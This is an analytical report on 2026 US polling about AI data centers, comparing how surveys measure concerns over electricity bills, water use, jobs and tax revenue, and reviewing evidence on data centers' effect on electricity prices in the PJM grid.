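The Searchlight Institute, a Democratic-aligned think tank, published a poll in October that asked voters which policy would lower their energy bills (*When it Comes to Energy Policy, Voters are Most Worried About Costs*, 2026). Only 11% chose a ban on data centers, while 21% chose limits on utility profits, 18% an end to the war in Iran and 16% a more efficient grid. A voter could believe that data centers raise bills and still think another policy would do more to lower them, so the 11% does not measure how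 many voters think data centers raise bills.

When Ipsos asked which everyday expense Congress should make its priority, 4% chose electricity, well behind health care (26%), housing (21%), food (17%) and gasoline (14%). Worry about bills may therefore be a stronger argument against a particular data center than a reason to vote for a particular candidate. But 49% said a candidate's position on the cost of living would matter most to their vote, and a campaign can present data centers as part of that issue.

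### Water

Pew's five items did not include water. People who worry about water may have answered that data centers are bad for the environment, but the totals do not separate water from air pollution or other environmental concerns. So the Pew trend can't show whether concern about water grew during the year.

In telephone interviews with about 1,000 adults in March, Gallup (2026) found that 46% worried a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centers and another 24% worried a fair amount. Gallup asked the question as part of a series on environmental problems and also did not specify what the impact might be.

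Polls that asked about water found almost as much concern about it as about electricity. In the AP-NORC/EPIC poll, 57% were extremely or very concerned about water supplies, six points less than for electricity prices. The gap was also six points in Navigator's poll, where 38% chose the concern that data centers would use up scarce water. Fewer chose less reliable electricity (29%) or approvals made in secret and without enough say for residents (24%).

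Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a telephone poll of 1,397 adults from March 19 to 23. Interviewers gave the 65% who opposed an AI data center in their community three possible reasons and asked whether any of them applied. Electricity costs were part of the reason for 72% of opponents, water use for 64%, and noise for 41%. Those percentages look higher than the AP-NORC figures, but they leave out everyone who did not oppose a data center. As shares of all adults they are much lower:

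Electricity costs: 0.65 × 72% ≈ 47%

Water use: 0.65 × 64% ≈ 42%

People who worry about water probably have different harms in mind. Gedeon Kebede, a 21-year-old student in Cincinnati, told Ramakrishnan and Sanders that data centers were taking water away from farmers and from places that really need it. He was describing harm to other communities, but someone in a dry county may be thinking of their own well. National totals do not show whether people worry more where water is scarce.

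### Jobs and tax revenue

Jobs and tax revenue were the only effects in Pew's January survey with more positive than negative answers. That month, 25% of adults thought data centers were mostly good for jobs and 15% thought they were mostly bad. By August, the negative share had risen to 24%, and the positive share was at most 24%.

The share of all adults who thought data centers were mostly good for local jobs hardly changed between January and August, even though more people had heard of data centers by August. In January, 34% of those who had heard of them gave that answer. If that had still been true in August, and Pew had filtered respondents the same way, about 30% of all adults would have given it (0.88 × 34%). The actual figure was at least six points lower. This suggests that either some people who once expected jobs changed their minds, or the people who heard about data centers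 more recently were much more doubtful.

The AP-NORC/EPIC results look more favorable to the industry. Labow reports that half of adults thought data centers would be at least somewhat beneficial for job creation, but only about two in ten thought they would be extremely or very beneficial. About a third saw little or no benefit. The question was easier to answer positively than Pew's. Someone who expects a data center to employ a few dozen people could reasonably call it "somewhat" beneficial without considering it mostly good for local jobs.

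Jobs were the industry's best argument. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% of supporters of a local data center said job creation was part of the reason, compared with 53% for tax revenue and 47% for the chance to create a tech hub. Supporters were only 24% of adults, so about 18% of all adults supported a local data center partly because of jobs. America Is All In (2026), a coalition that campaigns for climate action, published a memo by the polling firm Global Strategy Group with a similar result for Americans generally. Local, good-paying jobs were the most convincing reason to support a data center, and 39% ranked them among the top three benefits. In Navigator's December poll, too, the most appealing benefits were high-paying union jobs and growth in the local economy and tax revenue.

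Those last two polls described the jobs as "good-paying" or "high-paying" and asked how attractive they would be, while Pew asked what effect people thought data centers actually have. The results would be consistent if people want such jobs but increasingly doubt that a data center will bring them. That would also explain how jobs can be the industry's strongest argument while becoming less persuasive.

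One source of doubt is how long data center jobs last. Eriech Tapia, a Republican from northern Virginia who was generally positive about data centers, told Ramakrishnan and Sanders that he valued the large number of temporary construction workers they bring. Opponents object that these jobs are temporary. In February, the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research tested concerns about data centers for the advocacy group Climate Power by showing people two at a time and asking them to choose one. According to the firm's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), people chose the lack of long-term jobs in 58% of its pairings and utility costs in 64%. An average concern would win about half of its pairings, so the lack of lasting jobs was a fairly strong concern, but 58% is not the share of people who held it.

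Doubts about the local job benefits of data centers may also come from what people expect of AI. In the Ipsos poll, 75% were concerned that AI would eliminate jobs in some professions, and 53% were concerned that it would put them or someone in their household out of work. Quinnipiac found that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. People who expect AI to destroy jobs may give a data center little credit for the ones it creates on site, but these results do not show whether the people who feared job losses were also the ones who doubted the local benefits. People also worried more about jobs in general than about their own, with only 30% of employed people in Quinnipiac's poll concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete.

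The industry promises tax revenue, but people also see news about tax breaks. In a March survey for America Is All In, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 49% thought data centers receive tax breaks without providing enough relief to the community, while 16% thought they help fund schools and roads. The sponsor and the wording both favor the critics, so the three-to-one ratio is probably too high. Pew's neutral question drew about as many positive as negative answers in August, but the negative share had risen by nine points. In January, 27% of adults were unsure about tax revenue, more than for any other item.

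### Why polls rank the concerns differently

In April, Gallup asked opponents of local data centers to explain in their own words why they were opposed. The survey included 2,054 members of Gallup's panel, according to The Verge Today. Jones reports that half of the opponents named the use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% energy. About 22% mentioned quality of life, and about 20% mentioned higher bills or the cost of living, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026).

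Quinnipiac had asked opponents about their reasons only a few weeks earlier, yet its figures for electricity costs and water were more than three times as high. The form of the question explains most of the difference. People answering an open question tend to mention the one or two reasons that come to mind first, which the pollster then sorts into categories. A closed list reminds people of reasons they would not have thought of. An opponent who thinks first of lost farmland may well agree that electricity costs are also part of the reason when an interviewer mentions them.

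The form of a closed question also affects the results. In some polls people rate each concern separately, so they can call all of them serious. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a July survey by Morning Consult for an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, used this format, and the shares concerned ranged only from 73% for noise to 77% for higher bills. When people have to choose a few concerns from a list, the percentages are lower but the differences between concerns are larger.

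| Poll | Who answered | Form of the question | Electricity | Water | Another concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, March | Opponents | Any of three listed reasons | 72% (costs) | 64% | 41% (noise) |
| Jones for Gallup, April | Opponents | In their own words | 18% (energy use), about 20% (bills and cost of living) | 18% | 22% (quality of life) |
| EPIC with AP-NORC, July | All adults | Each rated separately, "extremely" or "very" concerned | 63% (prices) | 57% | 53% (outages) |
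| ARI, July | Registered voters | Each rated separately | 77% (bills) | 74% | 73% (noise) |
| America Is All In, published in July | Americans generally | Top three from a list | 38% (utility costs) | 27% | – |
| Boudreau for Navigator, September | Americans generally | Choice from a list | 44% (energy use and utility costs) | 38% | 29% (reliability) |

Electricity was ahead of water by 3 to 11 points in every closed question in the table. The two were level in Gallup's open question, but that result depends on how the answers are grouped. Gallup counted energy use and higher bills separately, while Navigator combined them in a single option. If no respondent gave Gallup both answers, the combined figure would be about 38%, roughly twice the figure for water. The open question is therefore weak evidence that people cared equally about electricity and water. It is better evidence that many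 opponents thought of data centers as using up resources, whatever the effect on their own bills.

Respondents choosing from a closed list also cannot give reasons that are not on it. Negative views of AI were among the reasons opponents gave Gallup, according to The Verge Today, but none of Quinnipiac's three options covered them. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute ran a randomized experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judged the other facilities on their own advantages and disadvantages, but treated a data center proposal as a question about the AI industry as a whole.

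Other comparisons also suggest that electricity use alone does not explain the opposition. Steel mills and smelters use a great deal of power, yet in Searchlight's poll the share of voters who thought building them was good exceeded the share who thought it was bad by 21 points. For AI data centers, the bad answers led by 37 points. They led by 39 points when the question described data centers that power online services such as cloud storage. If people were reacting only to AI, those data centers should have been more popular. People may now associate any data center with AI, or they may dislike data centers for other reasons.

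The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes new polling in which possible effects on community life mattered more to many people than power bills did. The article, from Harvard's climate institute, features the political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere. A very common concern can be a poor guide to who opposes a project, so this finding need not contradict the rankings above. In the Ipsos poll, 77% were concerned about electricity costs and 57% opposed a data center in their community, so at least 20% of adults were concerned but not opposed (77 + 43 − 100). Fewer people worried about daily life nearby, so that worry may better distinguish opponents from everyone else. Pew's results are consistent with that idea, because opinion worsened most on quality of life while opposition was growing.

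### Differences by party and age

Democrats gave more negative answers than Republicans on almost every question. The gap was widest on the environment and much narrower on electricity costs.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centers | 56% | 27% | 29 | Gallup, March |
| Data centers are mostly bad for the environment | 50% | 31% | 19 | Gramlich and colleagues, January |
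| Data centers are mostly bad for quality of life nearby | 37% | 24% | 13 | Gramlich and colleagues, January |
| Data centers are mostly bad for home energy costs | 44% | 33% | 11 | Gramlich and colleagues, January |
| Concerned that AI's electricity use could raise prices | 84% | 76% | 8 | Ipsos, June |
| Data centers are mostly bad for local jobs | 18% | 12% | 6 | Gramlich and colleagues, January |
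| Higher bills are the most worrying result of added demand on the grid | 39% | 36% | 3 | Searchlight Institute, published in October |

Some of the variation in the gap between the parties comes from the questions. The gap tends to be small when nearly everyone agrees, as in the Ipsos poll, or when few people in either party give the answer, as with local jobs. Pew also counts independents who lean toward a party with that party's members. But Pew asked the same people about the environment and energy costs in the same way, and the gap was 19 points on the environment and 11 on energy costs. Members of the two parties already differ over environmental problems in general, as Gramlich and colleagues point out, while members of both pay electricity bills.

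Both Republicans and Democrats became more critical of data centers. Between January and August, the share of Republicans who thought data centers were bad for quality of life nearby rose from 24% to 42%, almost the same increase as among all adults. Democrats drove much of the rise in concern about the environmental effects of AI itself. About two-thirds of them were highly concerned in the AP-NORC/EPIC poll, up from about half in 2025, compared with about four in ten Republicans. Democrats also differed by ideology. In January, 57% of liberal Democrats thought data centers were bad for home energy costs, but only 35% of moderate and conservative Democrats did, close to the figure for Republicans.

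Republicans were more likely than Democrats to see benefits in data centers, but about three in ten Republicans saw little or no benefit for jobs, only slightly below the share of all adults. Doubts about the jobs argument were therefore common even in the party whose president supported the industry.

Pew's large samples also show age differences more clearly than the polls on local opposition do. In January, 54% of adults under 30 thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment. The share fell with each older group, to 26% of those 65 and over, and Pew found a similar pattern on the other four effects. In the AP-NORC/EPIC poll, 60% of adults under 30 were highly concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 38% a year earlier, when they had been no more worried than older people.

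### What people wanted done about it

In the AP-NORC/EPIC poll, 73% supported requiring data centers to pay for upgrades to the electric grid, with Democrats and Republicans in close agreement. Smaller majorities supported requiring data centers to use clean energy (65%) and limiting how many new ones companies can build (62%). Most members of each party supported all three policies, but the parties differed more on clean energy, which about eight in ten Democrats and 56% of Republicans supported requiring.

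Searchlight asked a similar question about power bills and offered several possible payers. It found that 71% of voters thought the companies that own and operate data centers should pay for the electricity they use. Another 9% chose the government, and 7% chose all electricity customers through higher bills.

When Searchlight asked who should be responsible for updating the grid, 39% named the companies that own and operate it, 18% the federal government and 17% big tech companies. Only 5% wanted to charge all customers for the updates. These results do not necessarily conflict with the 73% in the AP-NORC/EPIC poll. AP-NORC asked whether data centers should have to pay for upgrades, while Searchlight asked about the grid in general and listed others who could pay. Voters can think that utilities should maintain the grid and still expect a data center to cover the extra cost it causes.

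Support for limits on construction also depends on the other answers a poll offers. In ARI's poll of 2,202 registered voters, 29% said the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits and that communities should limit construction. Another 42% said that data centers provide benefits but should have to disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules to protect residents. A further 14% said that communities should support construction, and 15% were unsure. ARI added the first two groups and reported that 71% wanted stronger rules or limits. It could just as accurately have added the second and third and reported that 56% thought data centers provide benefits.

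## How wording, knowledge and conditions change the answers

The AI industry's advertising campaign, which began at the end of August, could only work if people were still willing to change their minds about data centers. Polls and experiments from the previous ten months suggest that many people were, at least while answering a survey. Their answers changed a great deal when the question placed the data center closer to their homes or added a promise, but very little when it only mentioned AI.

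### Mentioning AI and moving the site closer

In April, Change Research tested two versions of its data center question in a survey of 2,702 registered voters. One described data centers as powering technologies "such as artificial intelligence (AI)". The other described them as places that "store information and process data" and didn't mention AI. The survey randomly assigned each voter one version (a split-sample experiment), so any difference between the two groups' answers comes from either the wording or chance.

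With AI in the question, 35% supported building data centers across the country and 55% opposed it. Without AI, 37% supported it and 51% opposed it. If each version went to half the sample, the margin of error for the difference in opposition, including a design effect of 1.1, is

1.96 × √(1.1 × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.51 × 0.49) / 1,351) ≈ 0.039,

or 3.9 points. The four-point difference in opposition is barely larger than that, and the two-point difference in support is well within it.

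Location mattered much more. In the same survey, opposition was about 12 points higher for data centers in people's own area than for those across the country. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) reports a similar gap from a poll of 1,003 registered voters later in April. They supported data centers in the United States by 43% to 34%, but opposed them in their own community by 44% to 35%. Both pollsters appear to have asked the same people about both places. People who have just answered about the country may think the local question calls for a different answer, so the measured gap could be somewhat too large.

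People may have cared about AI even though mentioning it had little effect on their answers. By April, many voters probably already associated data centers with AI, so the reminder would have told them nothing new. Opposite reactions may also have canceled out. In March, the research firm Escalent and the marketing agency Hahn asked 3,417 people in 13 states how learning that a local data center supported AI would affect their views. According to Escalent's *Data Centers Have an AI Problem* (2026), 26% said it would make them more supportive, 25% said less supportive, and 43% said it would make no difference.

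Mentioning President Trump seems to have had a larger effect. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) describes a January poll of 2,093 adults by Public First for Politico. Half supported a plan to build more data centers in the country, as did 49% of Kamala Harris voters. When the question instead described a push by Trump to develop AI models by building data centers, support among Harris voters was 28%. Among people undecided about the midterms, support was 36% for the first question and 15% for the second. The second question added both Trump and AI, so the poll can't separate their effects, but Change Research's result suggests that Trump's name accounted for most of the difference.

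### Whether learning more makes people more opposed

In January, people who had heard a lot about data centers were more critical of them than people who had heard only a little, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers' impact are more negative*. The table gives the percentage of each group who thought data centers were mostly bad in each respect.

| Effect on | Heard a lot | Heard a little | Difference |
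|---|---|---|---|
| Home energy costs | 67% | 42% | 25 points |
| The environment | 63% | 48% | 15 points |
| Quality of life nearby | 51% | 35% | 16 points |
| Local jobs | 26% | 16% | 10 points |
| Local tax revenue | 23% | 13% | 10 points |

These results do not show that information turns people against data centers. People who already dislike data centers may read more about them, or a dispute over a nearby project could cause both the attention and the opposition. In rural counties with contested projects, Global Strategy Group found that 54% of voters had heard at least some news about data centers in their community, compared with 35% of all voters, and that 46% had an unfavorable view of data centers, compared with 35% nationally. In urban and suburban counties with contested projects, 46% had heard such news, but opinion of data centers was close to the national average.

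Pew's figures could also reflect how many people had an opinion. People who have heard only a little about data centers are more likely to be unsure. As they learn more, some may decide that the centers are mostly bad and others that they are mostly good, so the negative share can rise even if the balance between negative and positive views stays the same.

A CBS News poll published in June fits that explanation. Few people claimed to know a lot about data centers, according to CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area*. Opponents of a local data center outnumbered supporters by more than two to one, and many people were unsure. Miller (2026), in *CBS poll*, quotes the finding that people who felt they knew less were less likely to favor a data center in their area. This seems to contradict Pew, but both results can be true if people who know more take sides more often.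 CBS concluded that unfamiliarity contributed to people's unease. But people who like technology may both read more about data centers and support them, so this inference is no safer than the opposite one from Pew.

People's own estimates of their knowledge are also unreliable. In the Politico poll, roughly a quarter of respondents did not know what a data center was or got its main function wrong. About 15% chose answers such as a factory for phones and computers, or a place where the public can play virtual reality games. Only 21% were very confident in their answers.

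An experiment can avoid these problems by randomly assigning the information each person receives. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports one such experiment, conducted in December 2025 with 2,247 registered voters from YouGov's opt-in panel. Everyone read that a Microsoft data center in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water and an estimated 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity in one month. A random third also read that this was as much water as seven golf courses typically use in a month. Another third read that it was as much electricity as 100,000 homes or a new aluminum smelter use in a month.

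The comparisons made little difference. More than 60% opposed a local hyperscale data center, and over a quarter were unsure. The experiment doesn't support some commentators' argument that people worry about data centers' water use because they don't know how much other industries consume. It could have missed a small effect, since with about 750 people in each group the margin of error for a difference is at least five points. Every group also read about water or electricity, and the consumption figures themselves may have put people off, since opposition was higher than the 52% that Change Research found for local data centers in the same month.

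### What people would accept in return

Several polls asked whether people would accept a data center that came with a benefit or a safeguard. Climate Power, which promotes clean energy, commissioned two of them, from Global Strategy Group and Blue Rose Research. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* reports another. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of corporate influence, describes a poll by the Democratic pollster David Shor in which the benefit was lower property taxes.

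If developers reimburse communities for the water and electricity they use, 43% of respondents favor new data centers and 41% oppose them, according to a poll from early 2026. AI Directory, a website that lists AI tools, reports this result in a news summary but doesn't name the pollster or give the full question. It also gives no figure for the same question without reimbursement, so readers can't tell from this result how much the promise of reimbursement changed opinion.

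| Pollster | Starting version: support / oppose | Alternative version: support / oppose | Change in net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research, Jan.–Feb. | Fossil fuel power: 31% / 47% | Clean power: 53% / 28% | +41 points |
| Global Strategy Group, April | No power source given: 35% / 44% | Clean power instead of fossil fuels: +31 net | +40 points |
| AI Policy Institute, June | No AI-specific rules: 21% / 57% | AI safety guardrails: 47% / 38% | +45 points |
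| David Shor | No tax change given: 31% / 44% | 10% lower property taxes: 59% / 18% | +54 points |

Net support rose by at least 40 points in all four polls, although the conditions they tested had little in common. The changes are large partly because two of the polls compared an attractive data center with an unattractive one, which was powered by fossil fuels in one poll and unregulated in the other. The AI Policy Institute says the regulated data center in its poll had majority support, but only 47% supported it.

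In Blue Rose's February poll, only 16% of respondents supported building AI data centers close to where people live, including near their own community. Yet 53% would support one "near your community" if it ran mainly on clean energy. Many of them were probably expressing approval of wind and solar power. In Global Strategy Group's poll, the share who thought a local data center would help their utility bills or leave them unchanged rose from 35% to 53% if the center used clean energy.

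Shor's offer of a 10% tax cut had the largest effect, but the Revolving Door Project objects that he seemingly made up the figure. Shor defended it by pointing to Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the largest concentrations of data centers in the world. A town with a single new data center may have much less to offer, and the poll did not test a smaller tax cut.

The prospect of higher bills, by contrast, reduced support. In the January Politico poll, support for a local data center halved if it would add $10 to people's monthly energy bills. At $25, only 39% of those who had been open to a project still supported it, and 48% opposed it. At $50, opposition reached almost 60%. The political scientist Christopher Borick told Plautz and Marshall that the rapid decline shows how fragile the support is.

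Winning over opponents looked far more expensive. In its June survey, the University of Virginia asked 2,642 people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% would accept only more than $1 million. In the Politico poll, an extra $10 a month was enough to halve support, and the median rebate would cover that increase for about 83 years. The difference is too large to ignore, although both questions were hypothetical and respondents risked nothing by naming a high price.

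### Tests of the industry's arguments

The most favorable results for the industry come from the Rainey Center's *Data Centers: Voters Are Persuadable, But They Want Accountability and Clean Energy* (2026). The center, a policy think tank, surveyed 1,010 registered voters in May. After reading that modern data centers recycle water and that many reuse the same water for up to ten years, 37% said this made them more supportive and 6% said it made them less supportive. The center concluded that opposition rests on misinformation and "crumbles when voters get the facts".

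The poll does not support such a strong conclusion. It had no control group, and the question ("Does knowing this information change your view of data centers?") presented the statement as fact and prompted people to react. Another 57% did not change their view or were unsure, and some of the 37% may have been supporters already. An opponent who becomes "somewhat more supportive" may still be an opponent.

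The center also tested eight arguments for data centers, and all had positive net scores. The highest score, +37, went to a statement that began with the claim that people had spread many lies about data centers. Lower property taxes scored +36, blue-collar construction jobs +35, competition with China +30, and cheap television streaming and email storage +26. Even the weakest argument scored +24, so some of the apparent persuasion is probably politeness or a habit of agreeing.

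The water message's net score rose from +20 in the Rainey Center's March survey to +31 in May. During the same spring, local opposition rose by about 19 points in Heatmap's polls. The message may not have reached many people, but its higher score clearly did not mean that opinion was moving in the industry's favor.

In February, the polling firm Echelon Insights asked 1,002 registered voters about promises to pay the full cost of electricity, save water, train local workers and forgo special tax breaks. Support rarely fell below 50% in any group, according to Davis in *AI Affects People's Feelings about Data Centers*, a newspaper column partly funded by the data center company Stack Infrastructure.

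The Rainey Center described the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which several large developers signed with the White House in March, as requiring companies to generate their own electricity. Given that description, 56% of respondents supported the pledge and 14% opposed it. When the Rainey Center later told respondents that the pledge was voluntary and had no legal enforcement, 15% thought that was enough, while 61% wanted Congress to make it binding. Only 9% had definitely heard of the signing before the survey.

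The same promise would probably persuade fewer people in an industry ad than it did in these surveys, where it came from pollsters with no obvious stake in the project. Escalent found that 15% of people considered data center companies a credible source of information about data centers, compared with 24% for local electric utilities and 30% for environmental and community organizations.

### Data centers compared with other development

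Data centers ranked last among ten kinds of local development in a Public First and ITIF poll of 2,007 adults conducted August 8 to 12. They were the only kind that more people opposed than supported. Even a power plant or other electric infrastructure had slightly more supporters (35%) than opponents (33%). When asked about nearby land described as having no other viable use, 49% preferred to leave it undeveloped and 33% preferred a data center.

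Public First had asked about six of the same kinds of project in its January poll for Politico, so the two surveys give a rough idea of whether people had turned against building in general.

| Project | Support in January | Support in August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road or highway | 53% | 48% | −5 points |
| Warehouse | 50% | 44% | −6 points |
| Shopping mall | 49% | 42% | −7 points |
| Train station | 45% | 43% | −2 points |
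| Data center | 37% | 26% | −11 points |
| Power plant or electric infrastructure | 36% | 35% | −1 point |

Support for the other five fell by an average of about four points, compared with 11 for data centers, so about seven points of the drop seem specific to data centers. This estimate is rough because the January question was about a data center within three miles of the respondent's home, while the August one was about the respondent's community. But support for data centers was equal to support for power plants in January and nine points lower by August.

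### Whether people object to AI or to local costs

Seb Wride, Public First's head of research, concluded that opposition to data centers was rising partly because of "growing concern about AI in general". His August poll provides some evidence for this. Asked what the country should build more of, people supported data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage by 42% to 24%. For data centers used to train AI models, 31% were in favor and 33% against, so net support was 20 points lower. The difference appeared among both Democratic and Republican voters. ITIF incorrectly described the 42% as a majority.

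This seems to conflict with Change Research's experiment, in which mentioning AI changed net support by only six points. But Change Research's version without AI left the purpose open, so voters could still assume that the data center was for AI, while Public First's version gave a different purpose. The Searchlight Institute also gave a different purpose in the October poll discussed above, and found data centers for online services just as unpopular as AI data centers. The 20-point difference may therefore depend on how Public First presented the choices.

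The claim about growth is weaker. Views of AI held steady in Annenberg's surveys while local opposition rose, although Navigator found that those views worsened over a longer period.

Views of AI could have increased opposition without changing, if more people had begun to connect AI with data centers. People who are pessimistic about AI would then likely oppose data centers much more than optimists do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found little sign of this. Only 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54% of nonusers, yet the two groups were almost equally opposed to local data centers. Clark and Halsey had found regular users about 20 points more supportive than others in December, so the difference may have faded as opposition spread. However, AI use is only a rough measure of opinion of AI, and the two surveys drew their samples differently.

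The communications consultancy Milltown Partners surveyed 6,872 registered voters and agreed with Wride. RCPmag's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026) reported that attitudes to AI and large technology companies were a better indicator of opposition than living near a data center. Only 8% of opponents knew of one near their home, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). But people who live far from any data center can still worry that a new one would raise their bills, so a fair comparison would test whether attitudes to AI indicate opposition better than the local harm people expect.

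A Harvard survey came closer to that comparison, although it did not include attitudes to AI. In November 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how a data center would affect their area and whether they would support one. About 40% were in support and 32% were opposed, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support it than people who thought it would raise them. The Salata Institute reports that this gap shrank by about half after accounting for expected pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor.

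Electricity may still matter. "Quality of life" is close to an overall verdict on the project, so it is bound to go with support, and it may partly reflect worry about bills. The order is different when people rate the importance of each factor themselves. In a survey by the polling company Zencity, 85% called electricity costs important to their support and 86% said the same of water, compared with 65% for jobs and 61% for tax revenue, according to Route Fifty's *Water, electricity remain major data center concerns, survey says* (2026).

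Ansolabehere, who designed the Harvard survey, concluded that people judge data centers much as they judge other large industrial projects. On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), data centers scored 0.51, between petrochemical plants (0.37) and car factories (0.57). The University of Virginia researchers drew the opposite conclusion from their experiment. They found more opposition to data centers than to nuclear power plants, which they attributed to distrust of developers, large technology companies and the federal government, according to Cole (2026), in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*. "We think people are channeling that resistance into data centers," the researcher Maura Austin told Kutner (2026), in *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*.

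The Virginia researchers randomly varied the type of facility, so their experiment is good evidence that data centers are less popular than the alternatives. It is weaker evidence about why, because they could not randomly assign people's trust or views of AI. Cole also reports that people expected fewer local jobs and benefits from data centers than from warehouses, which is an ordinary local objection. The blogger Andy Masley questions the role of distrust, noting that the largest data center companies have net positive ratings and that Amazon's warehouses are popular.

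When Gallup let opponents give their own reasons, half mentioned the use of resources and 14% expressed negative views of AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). AI may also have influenced opponents who did not mention it. The AI Policy Institute's poll suggests this, because opposition was 19 points lower when the data center came with AI safety rules, which would not affect a neighbor's water supply or electricity bill.

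## What measurements show about electricity bills, water use and jobs

The effects that people mention most often to pollsters are practical and measurable, though some of the opposition may come from feelings about AI. The evidence that data centers raise electricity bills is strong in PJM, the regional grid that serves 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, and mixed elsewhere. Their water use is small nationally but can be large for a single town. A finished data center employs few people for its size.

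### How a data center changes other people's bills

A utility has large costs for lines and substations that hardly depend on how much electricity it sells. A big new customer can lower everyone's price by paying part of those costs, but it can also raise the price if serving it requires new equipment that costs more than the customer pays.

Suppose a utility sells 10 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year and has fixed grid costs of $600 million, or $60 per MWh. A data center adds 1 million MWh of sales and needs new equipment that costs $30 million a year. If all customers pay the same rate, the fixed cost becomes

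($600 million + $30 million) / 11 million MWh ≈ $57.27 per MWh.

A household that uses 10 MWh a year, close to the US average, saves about $27. If the new equipment costs $100 million a year instead, the rate rises to $63.64 per MWh and the household pays about $36 more. The household breaks even at $60 million, the old average cost multiplied by the new sales. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026), a Columbia University review supported by Google's charitable arm, gives the same general rule. Growth lowers average prices only when serving the new demand costs less than the current average, and even then regulators have to divide the costs properly.

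Data centers also affect wholesale prices, the prices that utilities in many states pay independent power plants. Grid operators run the cheapest plants first, and the most expensive plant they need sets the price for all of them. More demand therefore raises the price of every megawatt-hour, including the ones households use.

PJM also has a capacity market, which pays power plants for promising to be available when demand peaks. An auction sets the price, and again every plant whose offer is accepted gets it. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that the price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024 to $329 for 2026. A plant that commits one megawatt for a year would earn about $10,600 at the old price and $120,000 at the new one, even if its owner builds nothing new. Utilities pass the cost of these payments on to their customers.

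A household in PJM can therefore pay a share of the higher capacity price caused by a data center several states away. The data center doesn't help cover the fixed costs of the household's own utility, because it is another utility's customer. Blocking a nearby data center would do little for the household's bill if the company then built it elsewhere in PJM.

### Capacity prices and new power lines in PJM

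The most detailed estimates come from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, which recalculated the capacity auctions without data centers and compared the results with the actual ones. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the latest auction to data centers, and $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the charges from the last four.

These charges were already part of the wholesale price by early 2026. In the first half of the year, wholesale power cost $114.50 per MWh, and it would have cost $103.40 without the data centers' effect on capacity prices. The difference of $11.11 per MWh adds about $111 a year, or $9 a month, to the bill of the household in the example if its utility passes on the average cost in full. That is about four times the $27 saving from sharing fixed costs. The true figure varies by utility, and it may be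 higher for households than for factories because households use much of their power at peak times.

The estimate also leaves out effects on energy and transmission prices (Utility Dive, 2026). That could be a large omission, since energy accounted for $23 of the $38 increase in the wholesale price from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. But it would be wrong to attribute the whole increase to data centers, because total demand grew by only 2.5% and a very expensive January pulled up the average.

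Much of the capacity cost comes from data centers that do not exist yet. PJM buys capacity at auction in advance, based on forecast demand. Utility Dive reports that the monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the cost in the December 2025 auction to data centers, including about $6.2 billion for ones not yet built. If some of those projects fail, customers may have paid higher prices to prepare for demand that never arrived.

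The industry's main reply is that other factors also raised capacity prices. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consultancy E3, attributes about half of the first large price increase to growth in demand, mainly from data centers, and the rest to power plant retirements and changes in the auction rules. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, paid for the report and reviewed it before publication. Its estimate is still close to the monitor's 46%, so the two sides disagree more about whether half is a lot than about the size of the effect. The figures measure different things, however, since E3's is a share of the price increase and the monitor's is a share of total charges.

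Supply problems made the effect larger. PJM's *2027/2028 Shortfall Paper* (2026) attributes PJM's capacity shortage to a surge in data center demand and global supply-chain delays. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, also concludes that obstacles outside the market are slowing new power plants. When developers cannot build quickly, high prices mostly benefit the owners of existing plants. PJM expects peak demand to rise from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030.

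New power lines are a separate cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on energy and the environment, reviewed utility filings in seven PJM states and found 130 projects approved in 2024 to connect data centers directly to the high-voltage grid, according to its *New UCS Analysis Reveals Billions of Dollars in Unreported Data Center Costs*. For over 95% of them, all of the connection costs were passed on to local customers, for a total of $4.3 billion. Only six were reported as paid for by the customer that requested the connection, according to Data Center Frontier's *Study Finds $4B in Data Center Grid Costs Shifted to Consumers*.

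Beer and colleagues respond that it is hard to assign the cost of shared lines to one user, because the lines may also make the grid more reliable for everyone. That is a reasonable point about regional lines, but it is less convincing here because the Union of Concerned Scientists counted projects that met the needs of a single large customer. But data centers also pay transmission charges, so households do not pay the whole $4.3 billion.

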